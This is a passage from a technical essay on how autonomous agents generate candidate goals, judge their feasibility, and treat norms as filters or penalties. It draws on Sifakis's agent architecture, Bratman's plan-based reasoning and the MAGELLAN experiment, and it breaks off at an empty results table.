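Both mistakes are easy to make. Sifakis lists the car's options twice, with stations A and B in both lists and either replacing the battery or returning to base as the third option. Each list therefore omits an option, and returning to base helps only if the base has a charger. One of his lists for the agent short of buffer space includes requesting retransmission, which would normally bring in more messages. He offers these lists only as illustrations, and an engineer would check them before using them, but a real list would be much longer.

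False goals tend to get noticed. If the car returns to a base without a charger, its charge stays below 15%, so the need persists and an engineer can see from the log that the goal didn't work. Missing goals are harder to find. Suppose station C opened last week, five minutes away, but the car drives 25 minutes to station A because C is not in its set. The battery is charged, the need ends and the log records a success, so someone checking whether the car meets its needs has no reason to look further. The car may waste 20 minutes on every charge.

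An empty L is ambiguous for the same reason. L can be empty when M is not, and under Sifakis's 2026 rule the agent then does nothing about a problem it could have fixed.

Other useful options lie outside M, because a meta-goal contains only goals that would restore the condition. For example, the car with a low battery could hand its passenger to another car. This would serve the purpose that made the battery matter, getting the passenger there on time, but the battery would still be low.

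A designer can find missing goals by looking at what people do when they step in. If an engineer fixes a slow line in a way that was not in the agent's set of goals, the set was incomplete. The 2025 architecture already lets engineers enter new goals, so a designer could compare each of these with the stored alternatives.

### Stored, derived and learned sets

Sifakis allows designers to store a meta-goal in advance, define it by rules or have the agent determine it through machine learning.

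A stored set is the easiest to check because engineers can approve every entry before the agent goes into service. Looking up an entry also takes almost no time. But the set goes out of date, as it would when station C opens. World Knowledge includes a mechanism that keeps the stored knowledge consistent, but it can't detect a missing goal because a missing entry doesn't create a contradiction.

A rule copes better with change than a list does. For example, "for every working charger within range, add the goal of charging there" covers station C as soon as it is on the map. Rules are also useful when nobody can write the list beforehand. *A Framework for Goal Generation and Management* (2010) describes a mobile robot that explores unknown space and determines what category each room belongs to. Its designers couldn't have listed its goals in advance because they didn't know what rooms it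 would find. They ran the robot with and without their framework for generating and selecting goals, and concluded that an integrated robot ought to have such a framework.

A rule still misses any goal outside the set it covers. The charger rule will never produce "swap the battery" or "call a van with a mobile charger". Such a gap can be harder to notice than one in a short list, because a rule that returns 15 chargers appears thorough.

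An agent can learn which goals meet a need by recording the ones it pursued before a condition recovered. It may discover remedies that its designers overlooked, but only if it tries them. A network agent that always responds to a slow line with a new route will collect no evidence about whether raising the line's priority would help. An agent can also credit goals that had no effect. If latency drops every evening when offices close, any goal the agent pursues at that time will seem to have reduced it.

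Letting the agent explore more widely would help, but a robot has limited time for free exploration. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* explains that if a robot uses this limited time to try to get better at everything, it acquires only shallow skills across many tasks.

An agent that handles each need separately can also miss a goal that would meet several needs at once. Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, draws on two findings from psychology. People prefer goals that they can reach in several ways, which psychologists call equifinality. Someone who wants company and can't reach one friend by phone will try another, and may post on Facebook if nobody answers. People also look for single activities that serve several goals, such as studying in a group, which is called multifinality. A meta-goal captures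 equifinality but not multifinality. Suppose a car has a low battery and an old map, and the depot can both charge it and update the map. The depot is one of several options in each need's set, but neither set records that it would meet both needs.

Muraven recommends that designers specify only an agent's top-level goals and let it discover lower-level ones through exploration. The agent could then replace a blocked option with one that nobody had listed. But his evidence comes from research on people, who start with far more experience of what might work than a new robot does.

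### Goals proposed by language models

Language models are trained on many accounts of how people repair, tidy and travel, so they can suggest goals that no designer entered. In an early demonstration in 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. The language model GPT-4 proposed each new task based on a description of the agent's inventory, health, hunger and surroundings, and on the tasks it had completed or failed. The overall aim was to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 also wrote the code to carry out each task, and Voyager saved working code for reuse.

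Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods that Wang and colleagues tested. When they replaced GPT-4's proposals with tasks in random order, the number of items fell by 93%, so the quality of the proposals mattered a great deal. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible goals, such as crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time. These mistakes were discovered when the agent failed. The experiment could not measure how many good tasks GPT-4 had overlooked. GPT-4 also proposed one task at a time, so it had already made the choice and the agent had no set of alternatives to compare.

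Jenny Zhang and colleagues built OMNI in the same year to deal with the problem of having too many goals. An agent can keep improving at trivial variations of a task, such as collecting slightly different amounts of wood. OMNI measured which tasks the agent was getting better at, then used a language model to pick the ones a person would find interesting given what the agent could already do. Agents trained this way learnt more than agents guided by their own progress alone.

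A goal stated in plain words doesn't specify how the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, a language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, a program that scores the agent's success. "Autotelic" agents are those that set their own goals. The model takes into account how difficult and how learnable goals are, and the agent trains on the ones where it is making progress. The code can still be wrong. For example, if it gives the full reward for standing next to a charger, the agent has no reason to plug itself in.

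An agent can also vet a language model's suggestions and show a person only the good ones. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs* (2023) describes a robot-like agent that does this with goals and actions. With a person indicating preferences, the agent completed 100% of its tasks, and the person mostly just had to confirm or reject suggestions instead of giving instructions in words. This is convenient and should remove false goals, but it probably does little about missing ones, because a person answering yes or no isn't asked what else the agent could do.

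*From Language to Drives*, the 2026 system that turns a user's purpose into drives, uses language models more narrowly. Once the user has confirmed the purpose, a model breaks it down into missions, each with a label such as "object_in_hand" and a weight for its importance. The missions are end states that the robot must achieve, so they are parts of a goal, not alternatives. The robot must learn for itself which specific goals and skills would fulfil them.

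Its designers tested it on three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each, they wrote 15 vague requests of the kind a non-expert might make, and they supplied nine pictures of the intended results. They report that the system produced valid missions and behaviour. If a model classifies a purpose as impossible for the robot, it returns that answer and the process ends. A wrong classification can therefore stop the robot before it has looked for a way to fulfil the purpose. The robot could carry out all three test purposes, so the tests don't show whether the models can identify an impossible one.

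Sifakis and colleagues would let a language model suggest solutions to a network engineer, but would accept the unfiltered output of AI agents only where it does not affect critical functions. Proposing candidate goals seems one of the safer jobs for a language model, since the agent still has to check each goal for feasibility and compare it with the others. But those checks can only remove goals. The model may leave out options that depend on local facts it hasn't received, or that people seldom write about, and its list will still look complete.

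### A home-help robot on an island

In *la VIDA*, Addison (2024) describes Alfred, an imaginary home-help robot whose stored goals no longer apply. Alfred gets separated from its family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar island with no rubbish to collect, clothing to wash or floor to vacuum. Its battery is full and it is in working order. Addison asks whether it should switch itself off or find something else to do.

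Sifakis's scheme would produce no need here, and therefore no meta-goal, because none of Alfred's survival or safety conditions has failed. A designer could add an operating condition that at least one of the robot's goals must apply to its surroundings. That would produce a need, but the meta-goal would have to include every worthwhile thing a robot could do on an island. Unlike a low battery, which limits the options to ways of getting charge, a need for something to do would hardly narrow them.

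Alfred still has its skills. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), an agent's actions and goals depend on what it has learnt and achieved, how it can act, and its environment. Only the environment has changed, so Alfred could start from what it knows how to do and look for new uses for those skills.

Addison's design allows some of this. It stores general goals separately from the states that would fulfil them, so a property such as "clean" can apply to a kitchen, to Alfred itself or, in principle, to a hut on the beach. The agent discards goals whose preconditions don't hold, such as cooking where there is no food. It also has a motivation system, with a personality, values and drives that come from its roles, such as Alfred's drive as a housekeeper to maintain order. Addison compared the agent with and without this system, and the results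 suggest that the motivated version pursues more useful goals.

These results concern how the agent selects goals more than how it finds them. Addison entered most of the goal library by hand and wrote a plan for each type of goal, so any goal that suits the island is there because Addison thought of it. Addison describes the library as a toy placeholder for a much larger one. But somebody would still have to foresee the situation, at least in general terms, to build a larger library that covers it, and the example is about a situation nobody foresaw.

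A language model could easily suggest goals, such as lighting a signal fire, building a shelter or finding fresh water. But most stories about castaways are about people, so the model's suggestions may not suit Alfred, which doesn't need water. Alfred might do better to keep its electronics out of the sun and stay where the family would look for it. To judge such suggestions, Alfred needs some idea of its purpose when there is no housework.

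### Specifying a vague end

Alfred's purpose is roughly to be helpful, but it is unclear what would count as helpful on the island. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in human deliberation. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai disputed this in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962), and David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that much deliberation is working out what a vague end means. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to decide whether that means walking in the hills or a week of museums before looking at trains and hotels. The holiday would consist of the week of museums, so the museums are not a means to it in the way a train ticket is.

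Henry Richardson developed this into a theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). For Richardson, to specify an end is to add detail, such as where, when, how or for whom, so that whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. "A week of museums in Vienna in May" specifies "a week of museums", but "a week in Vienna" does not, since one could spend it in cafés.

This account fits needs with exact conditions better than needs with vague ones. A condition such as "charge above 15%" is already exact, so the car only has to find a way to meet it. The delivery robot's condition, that other agents accept its assignments as reliable, has to be specified first. It could mean that they answer its requests, stop checking its parcels, or give it urgent jobs, and each meaning leads to a different set of goals. A designer who stores a meta-goal for a vague condition has already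 chosen one meaning, perhaps without noticing.

The main objection is that the account gives no way to tell a good specification from a convenient one. Alfred could specify "be helpful" as "stay in working order until somebody needs me", and then sit in the shade for years. Richardson answers that a good specification makes a person's ends cohere, so that they support and explain one another, and that the person may revise any of them along the way. This requirement rules out some bad specifications, but it doesn't rule out Alfred's if Alfred also has the ends of saving power and avoiding damage, because sitting in the shade coheres with both.

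People can learn from experience that they specified a goal badly. Someone who misjudged what would make a holiday interesting will get bored and can think again. A robot gets no such signal unless a designer provides one. In *From Language to Drives*, the signal comes from the user. The robot and user discuss a request such as "Place the apples where they belong" until it becomes a definite task, and the user decides when the robot has understood. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the robot's own ends, but users can approve a description without noticing what it leaves out.

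Automating the check is harder. To test their system, the designers used cosine similarity to measure how close texts were in meaning. It compares the directions of the numerical vectors that represent the texts. Sentences that share most of their words often score high on such measures, so "Stack the cylinders from largest to smallest" and "stack the cylinders from smallest to largest" would probably score as close in meaning, even though they describe opposite stacks.

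## What counts as a feasibility limit

A list of candidate goals usually includes some that the agent cannot or should not pursue. Suppose a self-driving car has 12% of its charge left, enough for 24 km, and its map shows nine chargers. Seven of them are unsuitable, each for a different reason.

| Limit | Why the car can't charge there | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constraint | Concrete barriers block the only road | Somebody moves the barriers |
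| Capability | The plug does not fit the car | An adapter |
| Resources | The charger is 40 km away | More charge |
| Time | The queue is two hours long, and the passenger's train leaves in one | A shorter queue or a later train |
| Authority | The charger belongs to a bus depot, and only buses may use it | The depot manager's permission |
| Operational design domain | The road is snowy, and engineers have approved the car only for dry roads | A thaw, or tests on snow and a wider approval |
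| Norm | The only way there is along a street where the law bans cars | A change in the law, or an exemption |

The right-hand column shows why keeping these limits apart is useful in practice. An engineer who finds only the word "infeasible" in the car's log doesn't know whether to buy an adapter, call the depot or test the car on snow.

### Impossible, forbidden or not worth doing

If the car tried to use each charger, it would fail at the barriers, with the wrong plug, and on the 40 km drive. The other two goals are forbidden but possible, because the car could enter the bus depot or drive down the closed street and charge its battery as planned.

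The operational design domain falls somewhere in between. The term comes from driving automation, where a manufacturer states which roads, speeds, weather and times of day it designed a system for. The car might manage the snowy road well, but nobody has the evidence, because the designers stopped checking at the edge of the domain. A goal can also fall outside the domain after the car has chosen it, for example if snow starts falling when the car is halfway to a charger.

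Whether time rules a goal out depends on what the goal is for. The car could wait two hours and leave with a full battery, but the passenger would miss the train. If catching the train is a firm requirement, the queue rules that charger out. If it is only a preference, the car can weigh the delay against other disadvantages.

Of the two remaining chargers, one is round the corner and the other is a 20 km detour. The distant one is feasible but worse, and it would become the car's best option if the nearer one broke down. An impossible goal can't become the best option this way, because the charger 40 km away stays out of reach however many others break. A forbidden goal is a harder case. If every permitted charger broke down, the rule about the bus depot would still apply, but the situation might now be an emergency.

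### The buffer that cannot grow

Sifakis's message-handling agent holds messages in a buffer, an area of memory, until it deals with them. When no memory is free, the agent rules out enlarging the buffer because it lacks the resources, even though it has the ability. It could enlarge the buffer a second later if another program released some memory. If it recorded "cannot enlarge buffer" as a permanent fact, it would keep ignoring the option after it became available again.

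The same shortage of memory that makes the agent want a bigger buffer also prevents it from having one. Similarly, as an electric car's charge falls, the car needs a charger more urgently but can reach fewer of them. An agent that notices such a need early therefore has more ways to meet it.

The agent's other two options, clearing old messages and asking other agents to send less, might face different limits. If a regulation required the agent to keep messages for 30 days, it would be able to delete them sooner but not allowed to. Other agents might refuse to send less unless the agent had authority over them. Sifakis distinguishes authority from the social skills of requesting and negotiating, which an agent without the authority to give orders would have to rely on.

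Some human conventions also limit what this agent can do. Sifakis compares message formats to physical constraints. People agreed on the formats and could change them, but until they do, a message in the wrong format doesn't get through.

### How the two papers divide the limits

In 2025, Sifakis and colleagues used "feasibility constraints" for almost anything that could count against a goal, including norms. Their table of what World Knowledge returns to each module listed the value system as a feasibility constraint, although its function is to estimate costs and benefits. In their private-line example, feasibility also comes in degrees, and the agent weighs it together with each goal's value.

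Feasibility can be scored by degree when it means the chance of success, since a 60% chance of a large improvement may well be better than a certain small one. But it makes no sense to score a prohibition this way. If the agent treats "the law forbids this" as a low feasibility score, a large enough benefit will outweigh it, and the agent will break the law even though nobody decided that it should.

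In the 2025 scheme, the agent applies norms a second time when it makes its final choice. It may reject a goal that would benefit it but do more harm than good to its environment, to comply with the rules.

By 2026, Sifakis had separated what is possible, what is permitted and what is desirable. Physical constraints are conditions the agent's state can never violate, whereas norms are rules an agent can break. Choice Making checks which goals are feasible, which ones the norms permit, and which of them is most desirable.

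This is a clear improvement, but a few limits still don't fit well. Sifakis groups a licence with acceleration and braking as a capability, but a licence gives a car permission to drive and doesn't change how fast it can go. His new list also omits the operational design domain. The closest entry is certification, which limits a car to the settings its certificate covers, such as motorways or cities. A certificate records that somebody approved the car for those settings, but the agent can't tell from it whether the car would fail elsewhere or just hasn't been assessed there.

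### Two checkpoints

The 2025 agent tests feasibility twice: Intent Management checks the need as a whole, and Meta-goal Management then checks each concrete goal.

An agent can meet a need if and only if at least one goal in the meta-goal is achievable. A complete first check would therefore include all the computation in the second, so the first is only useful if it is rougher and takes less computation. For example, if a slow line is outside the part of the network that the agent may manage, the agent can stop without looking for routes.

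A rough check of this kind is safe only for limits that apply to every goal in the set. Suppose a contract forbids interrupting the line during office hours. Moving the line to a new route might interrupt it briefly, but raising its priority would not. If Intent Management applied the contract to the need as a whole, the agent would give up even though it had a permitted remedy. The design of Sifakis and colleagues makes this mistake easy, because the agent proceeds only if the meta-goal satisfies all the constraints. The first check also covers how important the line is, a question of worth that the agent could answer better once it knew what each remedy would require.

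A need can also pass the first check and fail the second, for instance when the network has no idle capacity. A goal that passes both may still be beyond the agent. *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents* (Morreale, Bonura and colleagues) describes PRACTIONIST, a framework in which each goal has a success condition and a possibility condition. An agent commits to a goal only if it believes that the possibility condition holds. It may then try every plan it has, and every other goal that would bring about the first, without success. In that case, the agent believed the goal was possible but had no way to achieve it.

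### Should a norm remove an option or put a price on it?

An agent can use a norm as a filter, which removes forbidden options before any comparison, or as a penalty, which makes them less attractive. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2021) describes a strict filter. An obligation is a property that must hold for the system to stay consistent, and a prohibition is a property that must not hold. Between the two is a "viable" region where the agent decides for itself. The paper treats agents that maximise utility as a separate paradigm.

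Taken literally, this definition is too strong for norms, because it is almost the same as Sifakis's definition of a physical constraint. Agents do break rules, and an agent that can't represent a broken rule can't work out what to do after breaking one. For example, a car that enters a bus lane because of a sensor error ought to leave it, but has that duty only because it has already broken a rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to such duties in 1963, and logicians have struggled with them since. A designer who wants a filter should therefore apply it to the agent's options and still let the agent recognise violations that have happened.

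If an agent treats a norm only as a risk of sanctions, it may break the norm whenever the gain exceeds the expected sanction. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968. Suppose a delivery car saves €8 by stopping in a bus lane, and one stop in ten brings a €60 fine. The expected fine is €6, so the car stops. If one stop in five brought a fine, the expected fine would be €12 and the car would drive on. Sanctions can also be social. Sifakis and colleagues point out that a selfish agent will face the distrust of other agents, which matters if it needs their help. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) provides tools for reasoning about sanctions. It extends a language for programming norms so that a norm can carry explicit sanctions, and agents can decide locally which sanctions to apply and how.

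Sifakis uses both approaches. His car never considers running a red light, but he also calls breaking a norm a classic trade-off between better performance and a sanction. When he turns to whether people can trust machines, he argues roughly as follows:

1. An agent can break a norm, at the cost of a sanction.
2. Sanctions restrain people because losing money, freedom or recognition can make them suffer.
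3. Nobody can make a machine suffer in this way. A punishment would only be a negative score in what he calls a "fictional value system".

He concludes that we cannot give machines the same freedom to break rules that people have, even if we set an extremely high penalty for acts such as killing.

These premises alone don't show that norms must be binding. A chess program avoids losing its queen even though the loss doesn't hurt, because its designers made it prefer positions with higher scores. A negative score can steer a machine perfectly well if it enters into the machine's choices. What the premises do show is that a fine has no effect on a machine by itself. A €60 fine deters many drivers without anyone having to design them to care about money. It deters a car only if a designer writes it into the value system, and then only as much as the designer's number does. (The fine may still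 hurt the car's owner or manufacturer, who would then have a reason to pick a larger number.)

A better argument for binding norms, which holds whether or not machines can suffer, is that engineers can check them. If a norm only adds a penalty, whether a car runs a red light depends on all its other values and on how much it expects to gain, and a large enough expected gain outweighs any finite penalty. If the norm is a filter, an engineer can examine the rule on its own, although the car still has to recognise a red light. Sifakis similarly observes that if designers let an agent override a norm in specific cases, people can predict and verify that too.

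Norms can conflict, however, and a filter may then leave the agent with no options. Suppose the message-handling agent must keep every message for 30 days and must also delete a customer's messages on request. If a customer asks it to delete last week's messages, it has to break one of the two rules. An agent that assigns a penalty to each violation would choose the smaller penalty. To keep convenience or profit from outweighing either rule, a designer could instead rank the norms, so that the agent sets aside the lowest-ranked one when together they exclude every option.

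Emergencies are a more serious objection to ranked filters. If a passenger is having a heart attack, most people would want the car to cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry. Designers can write in an exception for this, but they won't foresee every emergency, and each exception is one the car could misapply or passengers could exploit. Penalties that the car weighs against its other goals can handle unforeseen cases, but only if it correctly estimates what is at stake in an untested situation. For serious rules, ranked filters with a few narrow exceptions seem the better default. Penalties suit rules such as minor parking restrictions, where a wrong estimate does little harm.

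### Existing plans as a filter

An agent's own plans can also rule options out. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that deliberation takes time, and that the world may change in the meantime and undermine the assumptions the agent is reasoning from. Their agent therefore uses its plans to limit how much it has to deliberate.

In one agent design, new options come either from working out how to carry out existing plans or from changes in the environment that present an opportunity or a threat. A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation. The agent drops incompatible ones unless they trigger the filter override, a set of conditions under which it should reconsider its plans. The override only makes the agent weigh the new option against what it had intended to do.

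This filter may remove an option that is possible, permitted and even better than the plan, because the agent cannot consider everything. The filter therefore has to be quick, and might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. A quick filter makes mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones.

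Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a replacement picture tube to fix a faulty screen and discovers that the contrast is turned off. Turning it up is incompatible with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. In another version, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie deliberates and correctly decides that repair is slightly better, but the improvement is too small to justify the deliberation. In a third, there is a spare tube of a slightly different type on site, and Rosie ignores it. Ignoring it is sensible if the spare is worse or if comparing the two would delay important work, but it is a mistake if the spare is better and the comparison would have been easy.

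Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it doesn't. No override can get this right every time, and adjusting it to prevent needless caution makes misplaced boldness more likely. They suggest setting the override according to what is usually at stake. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should reconsider replacing one whenever an alternative comes up. If two types of tube hardly differ, Rosie should stick with the one it brought.

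They left open exactly what the override should contain. Cariani writes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that most later work has either said little about this or replaced the problem with a slightly different one. The override must take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It also can't predict the result of deliberation perfectly, because deliberation would then be redundant. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough on a single dimension, one the agent can assess with almost no computation. For Rosie, that dimension could be the price of parts.

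A similar override might help with emergencies that no written exception covers. A norm would exclude an option by default, but a clear sign of danger to life would bring the option back for consideration. An override for norms would need much stricter conditions than one for plans, because a car that wrongly starts to consider running a red light puts other people at risk, while Rosie loses only a few minutes if it reconsiders a plan needlessly.

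## How an agent tests whether a goal is feasible

In Sifakis's scheme, Choice Making selects a feasible goal before the reactive module looks for a plan. But checking feasibility can itself require planning. To tell whether a car can charge at station B, for example, the agent may have to find a route there that the remaining charge will cover. If the agent does no planning during the check, it may choose a goal that no plan can achieve, but if it plans for every candidate, it does most of the reactive module's work before choosing a goal.

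The slow private line has the same problem. Sifakis and colleagues rate the new route as highly feasible because it needs only idle capacity on other elements. But those elements must also form a path from element 1 to element 9, and the agent doesn't know whether they do until it computes the route.

An agent can test whether a goal is feasible by looking up stored conditions, searching for a plan, solving an easier problem that may rule the goal out, or estimating its chance of success from past attempts.

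### Looking up stored conditions

World Knowledge lists the actions the agent can take and the enabling conditions of each. Designers could store conditions for whole goals in the same way, and the agent could check them in almost no time. For example, charging at station B might require that the station is open and its plug fits the car.

A goal is infeasible if any necessary condition fails, for example if the station must be open and is closed. It is feasible if a sufficient condition holds. Much of what engineers learn from experience is neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent using a rule such as "there is usually a spare route if a fifth of the ports are free" will sometimes accept an impossible goal and sometimes reject a possible one. Designers should therefore record whether each condition is necessary, sufficient or neither, so that the agent can tell how far to trust the result.

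Enabling conditions cover only one action at a time. A new route might need ten cross-connections, and the conditions for the first may hold while those for the seventh never will. Earlier actions can also change which later ones are available, so the agent has to trace the whole sequence.

### Searching for a plan

In propositional planning, the simplest formal model, the world consists of facts that are either true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Actions always work, and nothing else changes. A goal is feasible if some sequence of actions leads from the current state to one where the goal holds.

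Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as its square or cube, say), however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, including those in NP, which contains many well-known hard scheduling and routing problems. Computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

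The difficulty comes from the number of states. Twenty true-or-false facts allow about a million combinations, and 40 allow about a trillion. A plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Suppose a device has 40 switches, and the agent can only step through their settings by counting up in binary, from all switches off to all switches on. The only plan has about 1.1 trillion steps and would take about 35 years at a thousand steps a second. Turning on all the switches is feasible by the formal definition, but an agent with less time than that should not accept it as a goal.

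An agent can avoid such cases by considering only plans up to a certain length. If the limit grows polynomially with the size of the problem, the question is in NP. This is an improvement, but no known algorithm answers it quickly in every case.

Bylander's result is about the worst case, and many everyday problems are much easier. A car planning a route mainly has to track its location, so a map with a million junctions gives about a million states, which a computer can search quickly. The number of states becomes enormous when many facts can vary independently, as when an agent has to move dozens of network lines that compete for the same ports.

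If a search with a time limit finds a plan, the goal is feasible and the agent already knows how to achieve it. In Sifakis's scheme, only the goal passes to the reactive module, so the agent would have to find the plan again unless a designer added a way to pass it on too. If time runs out before the search finds a plan, the agent still doesn't know whether one exists. Treating every such goal as infeasible would make the agent favour goals with short, obvious plans, even when a more complicated goal would meet the need better.

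### Proving that a goal is out of reach

An agent can sometimes prove that a goal is infeasible without searching for a plan. It replaces the real problem with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything possible in reality and some things that are not. If the agent cannot reach the goal in the relaxation, it cannot reach it in reality.

Suppose a car can drive at most 24 km on its remaining charge, and a station is 27 km away in a straight line. No road is shorter than the straight line, so the car can rule out the station without checking any roads. A station 22 km away passes this test but may still be out of reach, because the road there could be 30 km long. The 24 km must be the farthest the car could drive under the best conditions. If it is an average, the car might get further by driving slowly, and the test could reject a station within its range.

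A common relaxation for propositional planning ignores everything that actions make false. The agent starts with the facts that are true now, adds whatever the available actions would make true, and repeats until no new facts appear. Facts only accumulate, so with 1,000 facts the agent needs at most about 1,000 rounds. If part of the goal is still missing at the end, no plan exists.

For instance, if every link into element 9 has failed and the agent has no action that repairs links, the fact "signal at element 9" never appears, so the agent can discard every goal of rerouting the line. But the test can also pass impossible goals. If two lines both need the last free port on element 2, connecting one uses up the port. The relaxation ignores this, so the goal of moving both lines passes. It would also fail to detect that a station is out of range, because it would ignore the charge used by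 driving.

Relaxations suit Sifakis's order of work because they are quick and never reject a feasible goal. Choice Making could test every candidate with a relaxation and leave the full search to Planning. Some infeasible goals would still pass, so the agent would also need a way to drop a goal when Planning finds no plan for it.

### When the environment also acts

Sifakis treats the agent and its environment as players in a game, whereas propositional planning assumes that only the agent changes anything. The agent chooses controllable actions, such as steering, while the environment performs uncontrollable ones, such as another driver pulling out. The agent's predictive model is a tree in which the two take turns. Each state that follows one of the agent's actions branches into one new state for each action the environment could take next.

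Such trees grow very fast. If the agent always has three options and the environment always has four, each round multiplies the number of branches by 12, giving about 249,000 after five rounds and 62 billion after ten. Sifakis therefore accepts a full tree only for simple systems, or up to a limited horizon. In chess, where the rules are exact, Monte Carlo tree search can build a useful approximation by exploring a sample of the branches and concentrating on the promising ones.

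Sifakis requires a plan to keep the invariant goals (such as avoiding collisions) satisfied whatever the environment does, and to keep the transient goal (such as arriving at station B) achievable. The second requirement is fairly weak, since a car can meet it for hours while parked in a lay-by.

A stricter designer could have the agent accept a goal only if it can guarantee success whatever the environment does. Checking for such a guarantee is even harder than ordinary planning. Even when the agent can observe everything, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. The requirement would also rule out almost every goal, since other drivers, for example, could always take the last free charger. But accepting any goal the agent could achieve with enough luck would rule out very little. In practice, the agent needs to know how likely success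 is.

Sifakis doubts that current language models can plan in this way. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning, produces a single sequence of actions. Tree-of-thought methods compare several lines of reasoning and can backtrack, but get no feedback from a changing environment while planning. He considers them adequate for tasks such as planning a trip offline. A plan from such a model is therefore evidence only that the goal is feasible if nothing unexpected happens.

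### How likely success has to be

Let p be the chance that a goal is feasible, a the cost of taking up an infeasible goal, and r the cost of turning down a feasible one. If the agent accepts the goal, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)a. If it turns the goal down, the expected cost is pr. Accepting is better when

(1 − p)a < pr,

which rearranges to

p > a / (a + r).

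Suppose the loss from accepting a goal that fails is a = 30, and the loss from rejecting a goal that would have succeeded is r = 70. The agent should then accept a goal if its chance of success is above a/(a + r) = 0.3. It should accept a goal with a 40% chance of success, even though the goal will probably fail, because accepting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 30 = 18 and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 70 = 28.

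Both costs depend on circumstances. A car with plenty of charge loses only a few minutes if a charger turns out to be broken, but a nearly empty car may strand its passenger. If a rises to 630 and r stays at 70, the threshold rises to 0.9. An agent loses little by turning down a feasible goal when it has a good alternative and a great deal when it has none, so an agent with one remaining option should accept a lower chance of success. Using a single threshold for all situations will therefore make the agent too bold in some and too cautious in others.

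The agent can also find out more before it decides. With a = 30, r = 70 and p = 0.5, accepting has an expected loss of 15. If the car can ask the station whether the charger works, and asking adds a loss of 5, it should ask, because a reliable answer removes the risk of either mistake. At p = 0.95, accepting has an expected loss of only 1.5, so the question isn't worth asking. Likewise, the agent should keep searching for a plan only while the loss it expects to avoid from mistakes is greater than the loss from the extra time.

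It can be hard to judge the chance of success for goals with many steps. Sifakis gives the example of language models that translate requests into database queries with 90% accuracy. If a task needs ten queries, the chance that all are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a threshold of 30%, an agent should accept an 11-step task (31%) but reject a 12-step one (28%). Small errors in the estimate for each step change the result a lot. At 95% per step the ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time, and at 85% only 20%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't correct them. An agent that notices and retries failed queries will do better.

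### Learning to predict success

An agent can also estimate its chances of reaching a goal from its own record. The simplest record is a tally of attempts and successes for each goal, so that three successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.3. But a tally doesn't help with a goal the agent has never tried, and an agent that faces thousands of goals will have tried most of them rarely or never.

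In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to predict its success on a goal from its experience with similar goals, so that it could choose what to practise. An agent that sets its own goals wastes time on those it has already mastered and those it can never achieve. It should instead practise goals on which it is improving. Researchers call this improvement *learning progress*.

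The agent practised in Little-Zoo, a text game in which it can pick up objects and use them to grow plants and animals. Plants need water, herbivores need plants, and carnivores need herbivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, so "grow lion" is possible in some scenes but impossible in one without water. In the main experiment the agent had 25,000 goals to choose from and wasn't told which kind each one was. About 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 involved picking something up, 800 involved growing a plant, 175 a herbivore, and 25 a carnivore.

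The agent used a language model with 248 million parameters, which learnt to act by trial and error. A separately trained copy of the model took each goal as input, and a small neural network converted the copy's representation of the goal into a probability of success. After each batch of attempts, Gaven and colleagues adjusted the copy and the network to fit the recent results. Because the copy came to represent similar goals in similar ways, the agent's failure to grow a lion without water could also lower its estimate for growing a tiger without water.

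To measure learning progress, the method compared the predictor's current estimate for a goal with the estimate from an older saved version. An impossible goal has an estimate near 0 in both versions, so the difference is close to zero and the agent rarely practises it. The difference is also close to zero for a mastered goal, whose estimate is near 1 in both. The agent can therefore tell impossible goals from mastered ones by their estimates, but not by learning progress alone.

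Gaven and colleagues ran the experiment with eight random seeds, for 500,000 attempts each. They compared MAGELLAN with three other methods: choosing goals at random, keeping a separate tally for each goal, and keeping a tally for each group of goals that experts had defined. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach at least 90% success on all four types of possible goal. The agent learnt faster with expert groups, but the experts had already done much of the feasibility test by putting all the impossible goals in a separate group.

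They also compared each method's predictions with the agent's actual success rate on goals that it had not trained on. The average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Tally for each goal | Tally for expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
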